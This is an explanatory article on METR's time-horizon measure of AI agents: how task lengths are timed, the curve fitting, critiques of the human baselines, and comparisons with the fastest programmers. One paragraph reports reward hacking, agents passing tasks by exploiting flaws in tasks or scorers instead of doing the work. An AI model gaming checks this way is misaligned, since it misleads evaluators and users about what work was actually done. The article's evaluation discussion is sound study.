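# How long a coding task can skilled people, the best people and engineers at leading AI companies complete, how AI agents compare, and why the answer depends on the budget

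## What is a task horizon, and whose time does it count?

A task horizon measures how difficult a task a person or AI system can complete, expressed as the time the task takes a skilled person. Researchers adopted it for artificial intelligence because ordinary test scores are hard to interpret. If a system scores 70% on one benchmark (a fixed set of problems with an agreed marking method) and 30% on another, the percentages give little idea of what it could do in an office. Hours are easier to understand, and they put a three-second question and a month-long project on one scale.

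They are also easy to misread. Someone who hears that an AI system "can do a 16-hour task" may well picture a program that works by itself for sixteen hours. The hours in that sentence are a person's. A skilled human being needs about sixteen hours for the task, and the AI system has roughly an even chance of completing it, in whatever time it happens to take. That time is usually much shorter. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. (METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and most claims of this form go back to its chart. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a program that lets it act over many steps.)

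METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and METR kept its outline when it enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026. The original set had 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and thirty hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours. The remaining 66 are single steps of a software developer's work that take between one and thirty seconds,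 which METR wrote to measure the weak models of 2019 and 2020 too. For example, identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, repairing the input files of a molecular-dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours. A program scores every task.

To time the tasks, METR hires skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt them. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years of relevant experience on average, and mostly attended one of the world's top hundred universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one baseliner needs two hours and another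 needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the ordinary average would be five), so one slow attempt affects the result less. This method excludes the many failed attempts. Of the 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues used for HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. They had no human timings for 21 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates instead.

The agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times each now. METR limits the time and tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) for each attempt, and counts it as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a success threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

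Last, METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. Write $t$ for the task length, $h$ for the 50% horizon and $b$ for the slope, which governs how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $t$. When $t = h$, the fraction $t/h$ equals 1 and the probability is one half, whatever the slope. For the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8. Then $1 + (t/h)^b = 1.25$, so $(t/h)^b = 1/4$, and

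$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/b}$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The ratio between them is 5.16, so $4^{1/b} = 5.16$ and $b$ is about 0.84. The curve then gives these chances:

| Task length (a person's time) | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
| 80 hours | 20% |

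The agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. It still completes a fifth of the tasks that take a person two working weeks, but it fails at nearly a tenth of the one-hour tasks. By the same formula, its 99% horizon is only about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the estimate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1, so this example is typical.

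An agent may reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can also complete tasks much longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes and completed several tasks of more than four hours. The introduction to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a widely used copy of the data, is therefore wrong to describe the horizon as the longest task an agent has ever completed, though the step-by-step account that follows is correct.

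### The clock and the test-taker

Baseliners' times set the length of each task, and these baseliners are the reference group. An engineer can also have a 50% horizon, which is found by giving them the same tasks under a stated limit, marking each attempt as a success or failure, and fitting the same curve. This horizon is also measured in hours of the reference group's time.

The professionals whose times set the scale can't always complete the tasks on it. They failed at nearly half of their attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, so they have a limited horizon of their own, and an agent with a 16-hour horizon isn't necessarily behind all of them.

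An agent's task horizon depends on whose time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment on real changes to METR's own code, in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held everywhere, which is a large assumption to make from a handful of tasks, an agent with a 16-hour horizon measured in contractors' time would have a horizon of between 53 minutes and 3 hours 12 minutes measured in maintainers' time. METR therefore advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Such a person lacks context, the knowledge of a codebase or project that someone already has before starting a task.

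Three groups of people matter for a comparison with AI agents. Baseliners are the best documented, since METR has timed hundreds of their attempts. The best human per task is whoever does best on a given task, which may be a different person each time, so this "human" is a composite. A frontier engineer does software or research engineering at a leading AI company, and is probably faster than a baseliner and certainly has more context when working on the company's own code. Any of these people can be the ones whose time defines a task's length, or the ones whose ability is being measured. The claim "a human can do 16-hour tasks" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies both who did the tasks and who would take 16 hours to do them.

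It also leaves open the budget, which is how much an attempt may use. For people the natural budget is time, measured either as clock time, which runs from start to deadline and includes nights, or as working time, which counts only the hours someone puts in. Clock time is a poor measure of an agent's effort because an operator can run many copies at once, so evaluators also limit tokens or computing power. Money is the only unit that applies to both people and agents. A budget can also cover repeated attempts. In best-of-k, someone makes k separate attempts and keeps the best result, which favors anyone whose work is uneven, as long as there is a way to tell which result is best. METR checks that its token limit gave each agent enough room, but every horizon is still measured at some limit.

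### Where AI agents stand

For most of 2026, METR had trouble measuring the best agents. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its progress report for February. The larger task suite from January helped somewhat. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on it, and the new values mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. GPT-5's task horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in the older figures. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists it at about three hours, based on the chart in April.

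To put an upper bound on an agent's time horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the agent fails, and the best agents were failing fewer and fewer of them. Lee reports a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, who works at METR, stressed that METR means it when it calls such a result "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

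The rule for scoring the runs can matter even more than the statistical noise. In June METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs. These range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks, and METR did not consider them robust. They can differ this much because an agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scorer instead of doing the work, which evaluators call reward hacking. Evaluators then have to decide whether to count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it, and more lenient decisions give a longer horizon. METR searches the runs for suspected hacks, and several human reviewers check them and decide the score. When an agent has very few genuine failures on a suite of tasks, a small number of these decisions can determine the whole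 upper end of the curve.

METR responded with a harder suite, TH2, and new estimates, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and describes the added lengths as estimates of how long people would need. Using estimates is understandable, because timing five people on a one-month task would cost five months of skilled wages and some of them would fail. But it means that the lengths of the longest tasks depend more on someone's judgement of how long people would take.

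The best agents now have a task horizon of about one working week, or some 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that level for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It takes both figures from The Information, a technology news outlet, and gives no interval for either. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, when OpenAI released Astra, would mean doubling about every four months, so the level and the trend roughly agree, even though they come from different suites. Given the intervals reported in the spring, 40 hours is still best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

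The trend in horizons is better established than their level. In METR's original chart, Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, or nearly seven months, from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days, though press reports of the update give that chart's doubling time as four months. Growth has since sped up, and the scale itself may have produced the change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that scale on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time, and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. The curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are nearly equally hard for AI systems even though they take people very different times. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes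 to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Alongside Lee's list, this makes the acceleration look more real, because the doublings came faster where they are harder to get. Models took about 6.3 months per doubling on the flat stretch from GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) to o1 (40 minutes, December 2024), and about 3.4 months on the steeper stretch from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the true value for Claude Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the second figure would be 4.8 months.

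Errors in the human timings could shift the horizons substantially. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart offers almost nothing of substance. Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived, which METR largely concedes, and that the people timed on them are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The objection to the sample is serious for the level of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between baseliners would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 16 hours could be 7 hours or 37. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, since a task that defeats many people is longer than the successful times suggest.

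The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't change the ratios between them. The test didn't cover one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the long tasks are longer than they appear, and the trend is wrong too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to settle this. For now, Witkin's objection is a good reason not to quote a horizon to the nearest hour, but a much weaker reason to doubt that horizons on tasks of this kind are doubling several times a year.

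A horizon applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI agent can do a professional's working day. In the November update, METR also tested work that depends on judgement by asking models to design new evaluations for AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before, while Faisal reports that no model clears the bar. These brief press reports are hard to reconcile.

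*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often agents working alone succeed at research tasks drawn from OpenAI staff's work. In October they succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. These estimates are rough, since a curve through two points has no error bars. The horizon doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend, but in October it was about one-eighteenth of a working week.

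Some of that gap must come from the work itself, which is messier than a benchmark task and harder to check. Some may also come from whose time is counted. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would take, with all their context, then contractors would need longer for the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues measured a range of 5 to 18 times longer. A factor of 18 would account for the whole gap, while a factor of 5 would leave a factor of about 3.6 for the difference in the work. OpenAI's summary refers only to hours of "human work", without specifying whose.

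## What horizon do skilled professionals themselves have?

Skilled professionals have a horizon of about an hour and a half by METR's own method. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the baseliners' attempts, including failures, as they did for AI agents, and found that the chance of success fell to one half at roughly that task length. They had expected about eight hours. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, and it seems natural to say that someone who gets eight hours can do an eight-hour task.

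Kwa and colleagues think the figure is artificially low, and they blame much of this on their own payment scheme. Taken at face value, it would mean that AI agents overtook skilled professionals in 2025. OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper, and the best agents are now at around 40 hours.

### How METR paid the baseliners, and when they gave up

Witkin, citing METR's HCAST paper, reports that 140 engineers made 563 attempts, about four each. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses. Anyone who completed a task got half their hourly rate times the average time the engineers spent on it, and the fastest person also got their full hourly rate times that average. So an engineer on $100 an hour who completes a task in four hours, when the average is also four, earns $400 in wages, $200 for completing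 it and, if nobody was faster, another $400.

Suppose the same engineer has spent three hours on a hard task and made no progress. They will earn $100 for the next hour whether they stay or move on, but an easier task offers a much better chance of a bonus. Moving on is the sensible choice, and METR encouraged it because it wanted to collect times from successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues say the pay scheme also gave people a reason to submit a quick guess. When they reviewed the attempts, they saw people give up on tasks they seemed able to complete.

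The paper compares its 286 successes with two different totals. They are 51% of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, and 62% of the roughly 460 attempts it counts for HCAST alone. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below half. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. The success threshold is their average score, so roughly half of them necessarily miss it. METR's own employees timed the tasks that take a few seconds, and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

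METR left people's failed attempts out when it set task lengths, for two reasons. Using them properly would have required many attempts per task, to learn how the chance of success rises with time. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI agent: they lacked the expertise for that particular task, got bored or were interrupted. But leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, so Kwa and colleagues accept that they may be underrating AI agents.

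They also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. More generally, they spent over a quarter of their time relearning things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding. So even the time for a successful attempt partly reflects how long the person took to get oriented.

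### Why 1.5 hours isn't a ceiling

A person's horizon depends on how long they keep trying. Suppose someone works $s$ times as fast as the reference group and stops after a budget of $B$ hours. A task of length $t$ typically takes them $t/s$ hours, sometimes more and sometimes less. If "typically" means the median, they finish half of the tasks for which $t/s$ equals $B$. Their 50% horizon is therefore

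$$h = s \times B$$

Someone of ordinary speed who works for two hours has a two-hour horizon. If they work for four hours, their horizon is four hours, even though they haven't become any better at programming. Someone twice as fast who works for four hours has an eight-hour horizon.

The rest of the success curve follows from how much the person's times vary. Write the actual time as $(t/s) \times X$, where $X$ is a random multiplier with a median of 1. The person succeeds when $X$ is at most $sB/t$. If the logarithm of $X$ follows a logistic distribution, the chance of success is

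$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{t}{sB}\right)^b}$$

which is METR's curve with $h$ replaced by $sB$. The slope $b$ is large for people whose times are consistent and small for people whose times are erratic.

For METR's baseliners, $s$ is 1 by definition and $B$ was up to eight hours, so the formula predicts a horizon of eight hours. Running out of time can't by itself explain why their measured horizon was only 1.5 hours. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If the other 20% split evenly between fast and slow, only one attempt in ten at a 1.5-hour task would need more than four and a half hours, and fewer still would need more than eight. Yet about half of the attempts at tasks of that length failed. The estimate comes from successful attempts, so the real spread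 is wider, but it would have to be far wider to explain so many failures. People of ordinary speed would have a 1.5-hour horizon if they stopped after an hour and a half. The baseliners' horizon therefore mostly reflects quitting, guessing and missing knowledge.

The formula assumes that a person's speed relative to the reference group is the same on every kind of task. But a security specialist may be three times as fast as a baseliner on one task and unable to do another, and familiarity with a task's context also changes a person's relative speed. The formula also assumes that the person uses the whole budget, which METR's baseliners clearly didn't.

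The assumption most likely to fail is that a person who fails a task would eventually succeed with more time. An engineer who has never programmed a graphics processor can learn how, so the lack of knowledge only slows them down, but some tasks need an idea that they wouldn't have in a month. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that a person could finish with unlimited time, and multiply the curve above by $q$. With $q = 0.7$ and $b = 2$, the 50% horizon is $0.63 \times s \times B$, so a person working at ordinary speed with an eight-hour budget has a horizon of about five hours. The horizon still doubles when the budget doubles. If $q$ is below one half, though, the person has no 50% horizon at any budget.

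In practice $q$ probably falls as tasks get longer and harder. Each extra hour then extends the horizon less, and the horizon stops growing near the length at which the person could finish only half of the tasks, however much time they had. That length is the real limit of their ability. METR's data can't show where it lies for a skilled professional, because nobody had more than about eight paid hours and many people stopped sooner.

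A task that nobody has finished poses a separate problem, because there is no successful time to set its length and somebody has to guess. METR's original suite shouldn't contain any such tasks, since Kwa and colleagues confirmed that a person had completed each task at least once, in some cases a staff member whose time didn't count as a baseline.

### How to count an abandoned attempt

Failed attempts contain information about task length, even when the person quit early. Suppose five people try the same task. Three finish, in two, three and four hours, and the other two give up after six hours. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the three successes, 2.9 hours, and discards the two failures. But the task would have taken each of the people who gave up more than six hours. Statisticians call such observations "censored", meaning that the true value is known only to lie above some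 limit.

The median time for all five people is four hours, however long the last two would have needed. Estimating a typical time on METR's scale requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Kwa and colleagues found that baseliners' times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Fitting a log-normal distribution to the three finished times and the two censored ones gives about 4.6 hours, some 60% more than METR's method gives.

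This works if the decision to quit has nothing to do with how much longer the person would have taken. That's rarely quite true, because people tend to quit when things are going badly, in which case 4.6 hours is too low. But someone who gives up because they don't know the subject has shown that the task is long for them, which is weak evidence of how long a qualified person would need. Thomas Kwa takes this second view in a note on the method's limitations that METR (2026) published in January. He writes that baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons, and agrees that treating their failures as censored times would increase the measured task lengths.

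The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, described earlier, estimates that counting the failures raises AI horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times also widens the confidence intervals, but only by 14%, because they were already so wide. The reanalysis puts the spread between people at a factor of 2.3, close to METR's own estimate of about 2.2. AI wrote nearly all of the code for the reanalysis, which ErnestScribbler has published, so it would be good for someone else to check it.

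The measured horizons of the best agents may also be too *high*. When measurements are noisy, the tasks with the longest measured times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated. The longest tasks in the suite are therefore probably shorter than their ratings, which inflates the horizon of any agent that completes them. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the best agents' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

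These two corrections nearly cancel. Correcting for the failed attempts raises a horizon by 28 to 47%, and correcting for the noise lowers it by 30%, so together they leave it between 10% lower and 3% higher. Multiplying them is crude, since the analyses overlap and METR is very unsure of its figure. Still, someone who knows about only one of them would conclude that METR underrates or overrates AI agents, depending on which one it is. I wouldn't adjust the published horizons in either direction on this evidence.

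### Comparing AI agents with people at each task length

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary bar. The curve fitted to METR's baseliners predicts that they would complete 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of month-long ones, so it seems odd to require 50% from an AI agent before calling it human-level. The post proposes comparing the success rates of agents and people at each task length instead. An agent's horizon would then be the longest task length at which it is more reliable than people, where the two success curves cross.

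Write $h_A$ and $b_A$ for the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and $h_H$ and $b_H$ for the baseliners'. Setting the two success rates equal gives

$$t^* = \left(\frac{h_A^{\,b_A}}{h_H^{\,b_H}}\right)^{1/(b_A - b_H)}$$

The baseliners' curve has a horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56, compared with 137 minutes and about 0.84 for GPT-5's. GPT-5's success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, so the curves cross at about four and a half hours. GPT-5 is more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones. The table shows the predicted success rates for both, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and for hypothetical, more persistent baseliners who complete half of the 16-hour tasks.

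| Task length | METR's baseliners | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | More persistent baseliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% | 51% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% | 33% | 50% |

On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period, and the post projected that AI agents would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. But the measure is fragile when an agent's slope is close to the baseliners'. Claude Opus 4.5's slope is almost the same as theirs, so $b_A - b_H$ is close to zero and the crossing point is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, a number the post warns against taking seriously. The measure also can't rank agents against each other once they beat people at every task length.

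The human curve is a bigger problem. If METR's baseliners had been as persistent as the imaginary ones in the last column, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would drop from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, with no change in the agent. By the formula above, a person's whole success curve moves to the right when their budget grows, so "human reliability" at a given task length depends on how long the people had and whether they used it.

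Extrapolation makes this worse, because it implies that people would fail 97% of month-long tasks. Companies routinely give engineers projects that last a month, and far fewer than 97% of them fail. The post suggests that a month-long task on METR's scale might be less like an ordinary project, which is often a long series of fairly easy steps, and more like proving a difficult theorem. That could be right, but nobody has measured it, because METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours when the baseliners attempted it.

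The post concedes that the baselines are weak but argues that imperfect data on people are still a better guide to human level than a threshold unconnected to people. That is a fair point about what to measure, because someone who wants to know whether an agent can replace a professional needs to know how often the professional fails. For now, though, the answer depends more on why METR's contractors gave up than on how the agents perform. A fixed threshold at least avoids this problem, and it is also the right measure when a job needs a certain reliability regardless of who does it.

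### Do the baseliners represent anyone?

Witkin doubts that METR's timings can support any general comparison with people. The original study had 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Many were by the same engineers, and most of those engineers came from one professional network. He argues that nobody can generalize from such a sample to all software engineers, let alone all humans. He also finds it bizarre that a study of how long people take paid them by the hour, since the slowest workers earn the most.

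The bonuses weaken the objection about hourly pay. If the engineer on $100 an hour stretches a task that takes four hours on average to eight hours, they earn $800 in wages and a $200 bonus. Completing two such tasks in that time earns the same wages but $400 in bonuses, with a chance of more for being fastest. The engineer therefore earns more by working slowly only if there is no other task to move on to.

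Witkin is right that three people per task is very few. With the spread that METR estimated, the average of three successful attempts falls within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. These errors partly cancel across a large suite of tasks, but the bias from recruiting in one network remains however many people METR times. If METR's contacts are faster than the average software engineer, the tasks take the average engineer longer than METR reports, and AI agents' horizons are also longer when measured in that engineer's time. So this bias, at least, wouldn't exaggerate what AI agents can do compared with ordinary engineers.

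Kwa's January note, a general reply to critics, doesn't mention Witkin but addresses many of the same points. In it, METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. Kwa says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25%. He concedes that the tasks with baselines have only a few each, and says that METR did only the work needed for a sufficiently robust result because building and timing tasks was so expensive.

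Kwa's defence is that METR mainly wanted to measure the trend. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If METR's timings were accurate for the shortest tasks and drifted steadily until they were three times too long for the longest, the error would be 1.6 doublings out of 13, which would change the doubling time by about 12%. This is a good answer to Witkin on the long-run trend, but it doesn't show that any particular horizon is accurate, and Kwa doesn't claim that it does.

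That answer is weaker for the recent acceleration. Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's objection that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in METR's estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. METR also relies on estimates more than it used to. They supplied the length of about one task in eight in the original study, while Nguyen and Fithian's statistical analysis puts the share at 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite. For tasks with both an estimate and successful human times, METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

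Over a short stretch, an error like that greatly changes the estimated doubling time. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 12-hour one takes 3.6 doublings. If the longest tasks really take a third as long as METR estimates, the agents have only gone from one hour to four, which is two doublings, and the true doubling time is 1.8 times the measured one. If those tasks take three times as long as estimated, the agents have reached 36 hours, and the true doubling time is about 30% shorter than the measured one.

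## How far ahead is the best person for each task?

When ten skilled people attempt the same task, the fastest usually finishes two to four times as fast as a typical one. An AI agent with a 16-hour horizon measured in ordinary professionals' time would therefore have a horizon of about four to eight hours measured in the fastest person's time. The range is wide because studies find different amounts of variation between programmers, and because "the best person" can mean several things.

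### Who counts as the best

Suppose a company has ten engineers and a hundred tasks. It could give every task to the best single engineer, the one with the best overall record. It could give each task to a specialist, with database problems going to the database expert. Or it could have all ten engineers do every task and count only the fastest result for each, which gives the best human per task, the composite described earlier.

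The composite is the hardest of these to match. Its time on any task is at least as good as the specialist's or the best single engineer's, because both are among the ten. But part of its lead is luck, since one engineer may look in the right file first while another, equally good, spends the morning on a wrong guess. A manager can choose people for their ability and knowledge but can't know in advance who will guess right. A company deciding whether to give a task to an agent should therefore compare the agent with the specialist it would otherwise assign. The composite is the right standard for testing a claim that an agent is better than everyone.

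Luck affects agents too, since an agent may fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. An evaluator who runs an agent three times and keeps the best result should compare it with the best of three people. METR's curves for GPT-5 and the baseliners show how much this matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

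$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches one half when $p$ is about 21%. The 50% horizon for the best of three is therefore the task length at which a single attempt succeeds about 21% of the time.

| | 50% horizon, one attempt | 50% horizon, best of three |
|---|---|---|
| METR's baseliners | 1.6 hours | 18 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 11 hours |

GPT-5 is ahead of the baseliners when each gets one attempt but behind when each gets three, because the baseliners' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Giving GPT-5 three attempts and the baseliners only one would make its horizon look seven times as long as theirs.

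The best-of-three figures are too high for both people and GPT-5, because attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. GPT-5 fails some tasks near its horizon every time, so more runs wouldn't help with those. Having three people try a task probably helps more than running one model three times, since people differ in what they know.

### The best of three and the best of ten

Picking the best person also shortens the time a task takes. Assume that people's times are log-normal with the 2.3-fold spread estimated earlier, so that about two thirds of people fall within a factor of 2.3 of the geometric mean. On a logarithmic scale, the fastest of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations ahead of the mean, and the fastest of ten is 1.54 ahead. Each standard deviation is a factor of 2.3, so their speeds relative to the geometric mean are

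$$2.3^{0.85} \approx 2.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2.3^{1.54} \approx 3.6$$

If METR timed its tasks by the best of three people, a 16-hour task would become an 8-hour task, and with the best of ten, a task of about 4.4 hours. An agent's 16-hour horizon would shrink by the same amounts.

The best of ten people finishes sooner than a typical person, but having all ten attempt the task takes more working time in total. Even if the other nine stop as soon as the first one finishes, the ten have together worked 2.8 times as long as one typical person would need. If they all carry on to the end, the total is about 14 times as long.

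### How much programmers differ

The famous claim that the best programmers are 28 times as fast as the worst comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968). The study tested whether people debug faster at a terminal that responds at once or by submitting jobs and waiting two hours for the results. Twelve experienced programmers each debugged two programs, one under each condition. On a program for evaluating algebraic equations, the slowest took 170 hours and the fastest 6.

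This ratio mixes the two conditions. Prechelt separated them in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (1999) and found a maximum difference of 14 to 1. Three of the programmers had used assembly language, which is much more laborious than the language the experimenters recommended. Without them, the maximum was 9.5 to 1. Dickey adds in *Programmer variability* that only eight of the twelve already knew the recommended language, and one learned it for the experiment.

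Larger groups also nearly always have a larger gap between their slowest and fastest members. With a 2.3-fold spread, the slowest person typically takes about 15 times as long as the fastest in a group of 12, and about 65 times as long in a group of 100. Prechelt therefore preferred to compare the middle of the slower half with the middle of the faster half. Across 61 experiments, the slower half typically took about twice as long, and the difference was larger when people wrote programs from scratch. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a spread of about 1.7-fold, while a 2.3-fold spread would give a ratio of 3.1. But many of the participants were computer science students, and Prechelt thought working programmers might vary more because their training is more diverse.

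*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) analyzes data from a later experiment by Prechelt. Among the Java programmers, the ratio between the quartiles was 2.55, which implies a spread of about 2.0. The ratio between the 90th percentile and the median was 3.7. These are percentiles of hours worked, so the 3.7 compares slow programmers with the median and doesn't measure how far ahead the fast ones are. The paper mistakenly concludes from it that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones.

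The most useful data here are from Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*. In one sample, 20 experienced Norwegian professionals did the same five tasks, which took 4 to 12 hours on average. In another, 494 developers, mostly professionals, did the same ten exercises on a training course. Jørgensen's reported variances imply spreads of 1.56 and 1.81, both well below 2.3.

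| Spread between people | Best of three | Best of ten | A 16-hour horizon, in the best of ten's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (METR's baseliners) | 2.0 times as fast | 3.6 times | 4.4 hours |
| 1.81 (training course) | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 6.4 hours |
| 1.56 (Norwegian professionals) | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 8.0 hours |

The higher figure may still be right for METR's tasks. These span several fields, so a baseliner is more likely to face an unfamiliar subject than a Java developer is when changing a Java program. For ordinary programming within one field, the evidence better supports a factor of 2 to 2.5 for the best of ten.

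It isn't clear whether the spread grows on longer tasks. Jørgensen links more complex tasks with larger differences between people, but Prechelt found no increase with working time and perhaps a decrease. Jørgensen's longest task was a web project that took 16 carefully selected developers 41 hours on average, about as long as the best agents' current horizon. The developer at the 90th percentile was 3.84 times as productive as the one at the 10th, which implies a spread of about 1.7. This is only one project with 16 people, but it gives no reason to think that a spread of 2.3 is too low for week-long work.

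The log-normal curve is also an approximation. It fitted best on ten of Jørgensen's 21 tasks, and a curve with fewer extremely productive people fitted best on another ten. If the second curve is closer to the truth, the arithmetic above somewhat overstates the lead of the best person in a large group.

### How much of the lead lasts

Everyone in Jørgensen's first two samples did the same tasks, so he could check whether the people who were fast on one task were also fast on the others. Lasting differences between developers accounted for 63 to 64% of the variation in the logarithm of productivity. The rest was variation in the same developer's results from task to task. Nichols's *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) cites a small study by Curtis that also suggested large differences between the same developer's times for fixing defects.

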